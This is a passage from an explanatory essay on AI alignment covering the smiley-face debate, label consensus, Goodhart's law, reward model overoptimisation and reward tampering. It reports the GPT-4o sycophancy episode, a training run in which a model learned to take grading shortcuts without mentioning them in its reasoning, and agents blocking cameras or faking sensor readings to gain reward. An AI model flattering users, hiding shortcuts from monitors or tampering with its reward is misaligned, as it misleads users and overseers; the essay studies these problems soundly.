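Hibbard had seen a draft of the chapter in 2006, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it on public mailing lists. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the kind of neural network in the tank story. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any person, and tiny pictures of smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions, because his imaginary machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a human face.

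Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can detect that two photographs differ by comparing their pixels. A superintelligence would certainly notice the differences between a smiling person and a molecular picture, but it could still classify the picture as a smile. A neural network the size of a planet, trained on the same tank photographs, would have failed in the same way.

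In his fullest answer, Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was a better description of what he wanted. But he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to do this if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. People rely on agreement about classifications all the time to know what others mean. Some cases would still be ambiguous, and no machine could match every person's judgement, but it would follow the general consensus wherever there was one, and there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

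By then Hibbard had also changed his proposal. From 2004 he wanted machines to keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward, and he no longer defended building in a fixed recogniser. Yudkowsky thought the new proposal had the same problem, because a machine rewarded for agreement might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

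Yudkowsky was right that being able to see a difference does not determine how to classify it, and this answers the charge of contradiction. Hibbard's point about consensus is stronger than his point about intelligence because it identifies a source for the missing information. The examples could include a vast number of human judgements about all kinds of things, rather than just a few hundred photographs. Whether a machine would learn from these to draw the boundary where humans do is an empirical question. Hardly any evidence was available in 2006, but there is now much more for photographs and some for language.

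### How people label the same photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, including cats, dogs and ships. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort its 10,000 test images. Each person saw 200 images, 20 from each category, plus some obvious ones as attention checks. After excluding 14 people who failed the checks, the researchers had 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each image. About 51,000 of these were for the 1,000 images of cats.

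When people labelled 10,000 images, their answers mostly matched the official labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives each image a score that is low when the answers match the label, and more than 80 per cent of the images scored below 0.1.

The remaining disagreement is partly due to the images rather than the concept "cat". They are only 32 pixels wide, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because blurred pictures make people's answers vary. People make very few errors on sharp pictures of clearly separate categories. Someone who mistakes a blurred cat for a dog would presumably change their answer after seeing a better photograph, but people could still disagree about whether a Highland hybrid is a wildcat, however good the photograph.

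Developers can use the disagreement in training. Suppose 46 people call an image a cat and five call it a dog. The usual method labels the image "cat" and trains the classifier to push its score for "cat" towards 1. Peterson and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the whole spread of answers, which here would be about 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Across eight classifier designs, average accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on a set of less familiar ones. The classifiers also became much less confident when they were wrong. The gains in accuracy are small, and the second set depended on some debatable decisions, such as counting zebras as horses, but a classifier seems to learn a little more about a category from the spread of people's answers than from a single label.

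*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* reports that as classifiers become more accurate, the images they still misclassify are increasingly those on which people disagree. Hibbard would have expected better classifiers to come closer to the human consensus, as they do on photographs of this kind.

### Whose concept is in the labels?

The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. It has no "cat" class. It has separate classes for tabbies, tiger cats, Persians, Siamese and Egyptian cats, and it isn't obvious which of these an ordinary striped cat belongs in.

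Each of the 50,000 images originally had one label, usually taken from the search term used to find the image. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original annotators only had to say whether a proposed label was valid. The researchers instead showed annotators a short list of candidate labels for each of 10,000 images and asked them to choose one for every distinct object. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation images in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Recent classifiers had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones, so some of their apparent progress had come from learning the quirks of the original labelling.

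In the most thorough re-examination so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12 per cent of the original labels, or about 6,000, were wrong. A third of the images contained objects from more than one class, and 3.8 per cent contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some of the errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others took an expert to identify. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was an American sidewinder, which looks almost identical, and the annotators confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

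Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines first and then apply them, but they revised the names and definitions of classes as they went along. They had a published analysis of ImageNet's problems to work from, seven annotators they had trained themselves, and a group chat for questions. The annotators still kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. At first they labelled every object they could find, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight.

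They label a toy or drawing with the class it imitates and add the tag "rendition" to show that it is an imitation. A researcher testing whether a classifier can recognise a drawing of a cat can include these images, and one who wants only live animals can leave them out. The labels therefore don't have to settle whether a picture of a cat counts as a cat, which depends on what someone wants the classifier for. Hibbard's machine would have had to settle the equivalent question of whether a smiley face counts as a smile.

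The corrected labels raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points, but they raised the accuracy of large models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 points. This may be because the classifiers had learned some of ImageNet's labelling quirks from training images with similar faults, whereas the larger models had learned what the words mean from a much wider range of material. If so, many of the larger models' earlier "errors" were disagreements with bad labels.

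The gain may be smaller than it appears. The new scoring is more generous because it counts an answer as correct if it matches any of an image's valid labels. The annotators could also see suggestions from AI models while they worked, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them. But the influence was not always for the worse. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators looked again at difficult images for which OpenAI's GPT-4o had given a different answer from theirs. In about half of these cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

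### Images altered to deceive a classifier

A classifier's errors look much less human when someone makes small, deliberate changes to an image. To see why this is possible, imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies the brightness of each of 65,536 pixels by either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and calls the image a cat if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 255. If someone changes every pixel by one step in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically changes by about

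0.001 × √65,536 ≈ 0.26.

If they choose the direction for each pixel so that the total always goes up, it changes by

0.001 × 65,536 ≈ 66.

Nobody would notice a change of one step in 255 in the image, but a deliberate change of that size moves the score 256 times as far as a random one. Real classifiers have a similar weakness, although they are not simple weighted sums.

Researchers had known about altered images for several years by 2019, but Peterson and colleagues wrote that year that image classifiers still did rather poorly on them, while people did well. When they trained their own classifiers on the full spread of people's answers, the classifiers became significantly more resistant to altered images, though not immune.

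*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay about the motives of AI systems, describes image models as still vulnerable to alterations that would not fool a person. It argues that they may nonetheless be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike those in their training data, and that AI systems with strange motives might be safe in a similar way. But it says that relying on this would be extremely dangerous with systems more intelligent than people.

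Altered images are the clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the original argument. A classifier can label nearly every ordinary photograph of a cat as people would and still have learned a different concept, with the difference appearing only on images that nobody would normally take. The altered picture may show a typical cat, so the errors aren't confined to borderline cases. But random changes hardly ever produce such an image, so these images matter mainly when someone or something is searching for high scores, which the next section covers.

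### What language models understand, and what they pursue

Language models learn the word "smile" by learning to predict enormous quantities of text, rather than from a few labelled photographs. In that text, people describe smiles of joy, forced smiles, painted smiles and the smiles of people who are lying. Developers then train the models further, often on human ratings of their answers. The models end up using "smile" and "happy" much as people do. Asked whether filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces would make people happy, they answer no.

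Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, asked a language model a question of this kind, and it answered as a person would. He takes this as evidence against "Magical Categories". Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that a simple word could convey all the behaviour a designer wanted, but Turner thinks simple words turned out to do so. He also thinks the vast number of possible concepts was irrelevant, because real learning methods have much better inductive biases than Yudkowsky assumed.

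In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that researchers at MIRI expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He does not claim that they expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to such a function, since anyone could describe an outcome, ask how good it was, and usually get a sensible answer. A machine that understood human values only privately would be less useful, because it might lie or refuse to answer. Barnett concludes that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had thought, though he agrees that getting a system to care about the answers is a separate part. A year later he put more weight on how language models usually carry out an instruction as the user meant it, rather than following its literal wording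 to an absurd extreme.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares reply that this misses the point, because the early worry was always about what a system would pursue. They say a superintelligence would easily learn to predict what people approve of, but this would not make it pursue the same things. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that "the hard bit is in making it care" about what people value, which an AI could of course work out by reading Wikipedia.

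The early texts partly support both readings. "Magical Categories" describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully mark out. Barnett and Turner think this difficulty has shrunk. But the same essay also supposes that Hibbard succeeds and the machine learns exactly which expressions count as smiles. The machine then behaves well while it is weak, but wires people's faces into permanent smiles once it is powerful enough. Better recognition of smiles would not prevent this. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, makes both points. It describes writing a rule to identify cats in images as "implausibly difficult" but says that a system could learn to identify them, and perhaps learn human values in a similar way. It also insists that working out the intended goal is not enough, since people know that natural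 selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

The timing did surprise MIRI. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to become so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their views. If a machine can understand ordinary words years before it is dangerous, people have time to use that understanding in training it. A language model can answer millions of questions during training about whether an outcome is good. People could already get human judgement on such questions by telephoning a stranger, but not millions of times.

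Turner's test is fairly strong evidence about understanding. It would be stronger with a case that nobody had written about, because the molecular smiley faces have long been a well-known example and were probably in the model's training text. The test is weak evidence about motives. A system that only wanted high ratings from people would give the same answer as one that wanted people to be happy, because people would give any other answer a low rating.

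Barnett's evidence about instructions is better in this respect, because it covers what models do as well as what they say. Given this evidence, it is hard to maintain that every AI system given a goal in English will pursue a disastrously literal version of it. But the evidence comes mostly from situations in which a model whose goal was to help would behave much like one whose goal was to gain approval, just as the two concepts in the table give the same label to every smile, frown and cat in the training data. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares are worried about situations in which the two models would behave differently, for instance when a system becomes powerful enough to obtain approval by other means. They argue that this could happen, but the good behaviour of today's models in ordinary use doesn't show whether it will.

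Hibbard's appeal to consensus has also held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Models trained on an enormous amount of human writing seem to follow the consensus on most questions about smiles and happiness. But where people disagree, as they do about whether Genghis Khan had a happy life, there is no consensus for a model to learn, and a confident answer from it would be just one of the opinions people hold.

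## What happens when an imperfect measure becomes the objective?

A program that searches for high scores can easily find images that fool a classifier, and other measures have the same weakness. In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistics on the money supply stopped being a good guide to the economy once the authorities tried to control them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

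This is too strong as a general rule. Aiming at an imperfect measure does very little harm under some conditions and ruins the result under others, and a little mathematics shows which conditions matter.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose a company has 1,000 possible answers to a customer's question and wants to send the best one. It scores them with a *reward model*, a model that developers train to predict human judgements of quality. We can write each score as

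*U* = *V* + *X*,

where *V* is the answer's true quality and *X* is the error. Suppose that both follow bell curves with an average of zero, that they are independent, and that one unit is one standard deviation of true quality.

If the company only wants to describe the 1,000 answers, the errors hardly matter, because they nearly cancel out in the average. But the answer with the highest score is not a typical answer. It probably came top partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be positive. The expected quality of an answer with score *U* is *ρU*, where

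*ρ* = Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

is the reliability of the score. If the reliability is 0.7, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.1.

With a reliability of 0.7, the variance of the scores is 1/0.7, so their standard deviation is about 1.195. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.195 ≈ 3.87. The expected quality of that answer is 0.7 × 3.87 ≈ 2.71, compared with 3.24 if the measure were perfect.

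| Answers to choose from | Top score | True quality of the top-scoring answer | True quality of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.81 | 4.07 | 4.86 |

The top score increasingly exaggerates the quality of the answer as the company searches harder. But the answer itself keeps getting better, and it always has √0.7, or about 84 per cent, of the quality that a perfect measure would have found. If the measure's reliability were only 0.2, the figure would still be about 45 per cent.

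These assumptions are partly realistic. Many scores roughly follow a bell curve near the middle, where most of the data are, but that is weak evidence about the extremes, where the winner comes from. Reliability is also easy to overestimate, because an error that recurs each time looks like part of the true value. For example, if the ladder question makes people think of wealth, it may raise a rich person's score by the same amount both times. But an error that affects every score equally, like that of the stretched steel tape, does not change which answer comes top.

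### Errors with heavier tails

Extreme values are very rare on a bell curve. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Human heights are light-tailed, so if two people's heights add up to 4.2 metres, both people are probably very tall. Fortunes are heavy-tailed, so if two people's fortunes add up to £10 billion, probably only one of them is a billionaire.

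When errors have heavy tails, a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error in the score of an ordinary answer, as in the £10 billion example. The table below compares bell-curve errors with errors that follow a standard heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom). Both columns have the same spread of errors, and therefore the same reliability of 0.7.

| Score | Expected quality, bell-curve errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
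|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

About 99 answers in 100 score below 3 on either measure, and in that range the two measures are almost equally good. Above 3, a higher score from the heavy-tailed measure is a sign of a worse answer. About one answer in 3,000 scores above 6 with heavy-tailed errors, compared with about one in four million with bell-curve errors. A company that tested both measures on a few hundred typical answers would probably not notice any difference.

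Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that error and quality are independent, that the error has heavy tails (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that quality has sufficiently lighter tails. If someone then accepts only answers that score above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold, the expected quality of those answers falls back to the average quality of all answers. If the error instead has light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the accepted answers rises without limit.

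Developers usually go further than choosing among answers. They train the language model itself to produce answers that score highly, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*,

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the chance that the trained model produces answer *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the chance that the original model does. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original will stay where the reward model is accurate.

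This penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the original model gives an answer that wrongly scores 10,000 once in 10¹² attempts. The trained model does so once in 1,000 attempts but otherwise behaves the same. The average score rises by 10, but the divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02, because so few answers have changed. Always choosing the best of 1,000 answers has a divergence of about 5.9 and, in the earlier example, raises the score by less than 4. Kwa and colleagues proved that whenever scores have heavy tails, some model can have an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They add that training will not necessarily find such a model.

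They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some written by a chatbot. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although one set was ambiguous. A program that searched for high-scoring sequences found none with enormous scores, but it could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Heavy tails do not seem to be the usual problem with reward models at present. They could become a problem if developers reward systems for outcomes in the world, since some of these, such as financial returns, have heavy tails.

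The independence assumption is much less realistic, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. Without it, even light-tailed errors can be disastrous. For example, a score might be exactly right for unusually good and unusually bad answers but have a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary answers (those with a quality between −1 and 1). The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the score looks fair. But an answer with a true quality of 10 or more occurs about once in 10²³ attempts, while an ordinary answer scores that high about four times in ten million. Almost all answers that score 10 are therefore ordinary.

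### When the measure leaves something out

A measure can also fail without any random error, because it omits part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case and gives the example of a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes. The attributes compete for users' limited attention, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers have the system maximise revenue plus engagement.

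Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 units each of diversity and well-being, and the system steadily shifts attention from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the system maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
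| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves the site, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, each further gain in the system's objective lowers the true value. The last step is the worst trade-off, raising the objective by about 1 per cent and lowering the true value by 12 per cent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an objective omits at least one attribute people value, a system that optimises it indefinitely will eventually push the true value below any given level, under certain conditions. People must always prefer more of each attribute, and increasing any attribute must use up some of a limited resource. Changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses. Finally, at least one omitted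 attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring the true value down to that level.

Competition for attention, money and time is a realistic assumption, and so are diminishing returns. The assumption that an omitted attribute always uses up resources is less realistic. If unhappy users leave the site, keeping them happy helps revenue, so a system that maximises revenue gives well-being some protection even though its objective omits it. The theorem also concerns unlimited optimisation. In the example, a system that stopped early enough would do good, so the result depends on how hard the system optimises and whether anyone notices the harm in time. The harm may be hard to notice, because the objective keeps rising throughout and the designers left out well-being because it is hard to measure.

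### Experiments on reward models

To test whether optimising for a reward model's scores makes answers worse, researchers need to know the answers' true quality, and collecting enough human judgements is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised answers for the scores of these imperfect copies, and then scored the answers with the gold-standard model. The gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell, while the copies' scores kept improving. This happened both when they chose the best of many answers and when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning.

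For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* depend on things such as the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.4, for example, the gain is 1.5 at a divergence of 5, peaks at 1.8 at a divergence of about 20, falls to 0.8 at 100, and disappears at about 150. Most of the benefit comes early.

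The decline is unexpected if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, because quality should then be able to keep rising. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because whatever produces an unusually large error also tends to make the answer worse.

Some newer training methods use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted their results well when the language model GPT-4 judged quality. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so removing one known error from a proxy is not always enough.

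Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, investigated how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold-standard model had 70 billion adjustable weights, and the reward models that learned from it had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The achievable improvement was roughly proportional to

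√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, allowing more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks making things worse. More data raises the ceiling, but very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log *M*, so it raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent.

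Aouad and colleagues say that the task resembles choosing among independent draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is very close to the example of the 1,000 answers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict when a reward model will stop being useful. But all three sets of experiments treat an AI model's judgement as the "true" quality. They therefore show how a reward model departs from the judgement it was trained to copy, but can't reveal faults in that judgement, such as a bias towards flattery learned from people.

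### The chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were useful because a thumbs down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

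Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user trial relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of evidence the company had just added to the training. If users rate flattering answers too highly, their ratings will distort the test as well as the training. Trying the model on more users would not have revealed the fault, just as taking more readings with the stretched tape would not reveal its error.

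OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a company statement reproduced on its community forum, says that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is a good example of an objective that leaves something out, because a thumbs up records how someone feels about one answer, not whether months of such answers are good for them. It is weaker evidence that rewarding these ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish an experiment isolating the new reward.

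### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. If training also rewards or penalises this reasoning, it becomes part of the training objective.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any model it released. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would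 have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model mostly learned to write less about shortcuts, and hardly any of the fall in shortcut-related words came from better behaviour.

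In a similar run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the change. The result comes from only one small run, and the size of the effect may well differ in others, but it illustrates Goodhart's law clearly. The written reasoning was a good measure before the pressure had any effect, when it revealed nearly 89 per cent of the shortcuts, but by the end it revealed less than 64 per cent.

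### When optimising a proxy helps

It can still be reasonable to optimise an imperfect measure. People have no perfect measure for most of what they care about, and doing nothing also has drawbacks. In every example above where the measure started out reasonably good, the first part of the optimisation helped. Choosing the best of ten answers using a measure with a reliability of 0.7 gets most of the available improvement, heavy-tailed errors do little damage to moderate scores, and optimising against the imperfect reward models raised the gold-standard score before lowering it.

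The website's designers could also change the objective over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the limited resource that increase uses. Here it equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's current level. At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should pursue revenue and engagement first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If diversity had been too low at the start instead, they should have begun with diversity.

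They proved that this works more generally. If people always choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, hold their valuation of the others fixed, and revise the choice often enough, every step increases the true value until the sensitivities even out. This requires that the system waste no resources and change the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond. If the system can also keep the unmentioned attributes exactly as they are during each step, a slightly different rule, which trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, eventually reaches the best possible outcome. They acknowledge that keeping everything else unchanged is very hard in practice.

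These results show that an incomplete objective need not end in disaster, as long as people know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those they cannot measure well. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days because the flattery was obvious once millions of people were using it and the previous version was still available. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block future releases over such problems even when the numbers looked good. A slow decline in users' well-being over several years would be much harder to detect, and restoring an old model would not undo it.

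Revising an objective also works only while people can still change it and the information they use is genuine. A system that can tamper with its own measuring instrument can also raise its score that way, and people relying on the measurements would then see no reason to change anything.

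## Can an objective refer to the thing itself and not to its measurement?

A household thermostat's objective, such as "keep the living room at 20 °C", is clear because temperature is a well-defined quantity. But the thermostat responds only to its sensor. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the sensor may read 25 °C, and the heating stays off while the room gets cold.

Someone who gives a machine an objective has to specify what they want and, as a separate task, make the machine pursue that instead of an instrument's reading. Making a thermostat control the room's temperature instead of its sensor's reading does not require a better definition of temperature. Even with a perfect sensor, people would still have to decide what counts as happiness.

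### Tampering with the instrument

A thermostat cannot move the lamp, but a machine that plans its actions might. *Defining AI wireheading* describes an imagined AI system that is rewarded for raising air pressure. It could build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. The essay calls this *wireheading*, roughly defined as manipulating a narrow measuring channel instead of moving towards the goal that the channel is supposed to measure. If the system instead filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really would rise, so the barometers would be right and the fault would lie in what the designers had asked for. Some cases fall in between. If the domes grew and merged until one covered the planet, the system would at some point have achieved the goal it was given.

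*MONA* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an agent on a grid that scores 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score more than once. Even if blocking the camera takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses 0.2 points and gains 1, so an agent that maximises its score will do it.

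In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that this difficulty is general to agents that learn their goal from rewards. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, and leave the agent to work out what satisfied them. The agent could hypothesize that they liked the state of the world, or that they liked the sending of the reward. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so no observation can refute the second.

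The argument about reward tampering concerns an idealised agent that looks for whatever explains its rewards. Some AI researchers think that real training instead strengthens the behaviour that led to a reward, and that the resulting system may pursue something other than reward. If they are right, tampering is less likely, but the designers still have to find out what the system does pursue.

### Rewarding what the system believes

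*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that earns rewards for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. The agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The paper discusses a possible solution that Hibbard suggested in 2012, which is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its latest observation. An agent that has taped a picture to its camera has the information to work out that there are no more diamonds than before, so it earns no reward for the picture.

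A thermostat of this kind would need a model of the house. It could infer that the room was cold, even though the sensor gave a warm reading, from frost on the windows and a record of someone switching on a lamp beside the sensor.

Rewarding a system's beliefs works only if the reward rule can interpret them. Suppose a room is either warm or cold, and one model represents 90 per cent confidence that it is warm as (0.9, 0.1). Another model lists the possibilities in the opposite order and represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A rule that rewards a high first number would reward belief in a warm room with the first model and belief in a cold room with the second. Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewarding beliefs can prevent this kind of tampering if the rule can tell from the beliefs whether the system has done its task. Someone therefore has to identify which part of the system's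 model represents "warm", or "diamond".

### Diamonds in a changing model

"Diamond" is easy to define in chemistry. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. It asks how one could build a machine, even with unlimited computing power, that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately pointless, which removes the difficulty of defining human values and leaves only that of connecting a clear definition to the world.

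Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In their machine's model of the world, every atom is a record containing a number for its element and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon has the number 6. The programmers write an objective that counts the records numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. At first this counts diamond correctly.

Then the machine learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. If it replaces its old model with one that describes these particles, the new model has no records numbered 6, so the count is zero whatever the machine does. If the programmers have forced it to keep modeling the world as indivisible atoms, it will look for the simplest universe of such atoms that explains its observations. According to Arbital, this would be a universe containing an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and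 feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in that imaginary outer universe, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

A person who learned about nuclei would simply say that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Metrologists did something similar in 1967 when they chose a number of caesium cycles to match the astronomers' second, but they knew what they wanted the old second for and checked the match themselves. According to the article, nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for carrying a machine's objective over from an old model to a new one, and the problem will probably arise long before a machine discovers new physics, because a machine may find a more efficient way to represent the diamonds already in its model.

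Carrying the objective over can also raise questions that the old definition did not cover. Once the machine's model includes neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. A companion article, Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, including carbon-14. But half of any amount of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so someone who wanted diamonds because they last would exclude it.

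Perhaps the programmers could label examples instead of writing a definition. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers this approach for a system that learns to build bridges. If the system learns to recognise bridge-building from camera images, it can satisfy its objective by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The essay therefore suggests training a classifier on the system's model of the physical world, where a video is clearly not a bridge. When that model changes, as it would with the discovery of nuclei, the system can relearn the classifier from the same examples.

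This seems a real improvement, but a second concept, "situations that these people labelled as bridges", fits the training examples at least as well as "bridge" does. Negative examples cannot rule it out, because people would have to label the same example both ways. As with Yudkowsky's smiles, the system may still learn the right concept, because "bridge" is probably simpler. But mistakes in the labels favour the wrong concept. If people mislabel one example in a hundred, the wrong concept still matches every label, while "bridge" does not match that one.

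The essay tentatively suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which bridges exist but nobody labels them. This would distinguish "bridge" from "labelled as a bridge". But people can judge such cases only if the system can describe its hypotheses in terms they understand, which the essay acknowledges is a large problem in itself.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, stated the general difficulty in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*. He begins with a person who is much more rational than real people. This person's model of the world, *M*, is a network of variables, *X*, with arrows from causes to effects. A function *u* says how good each state of those variables would be, and the person chooses the action *a* that maximises

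E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A* = *a*), *M*].

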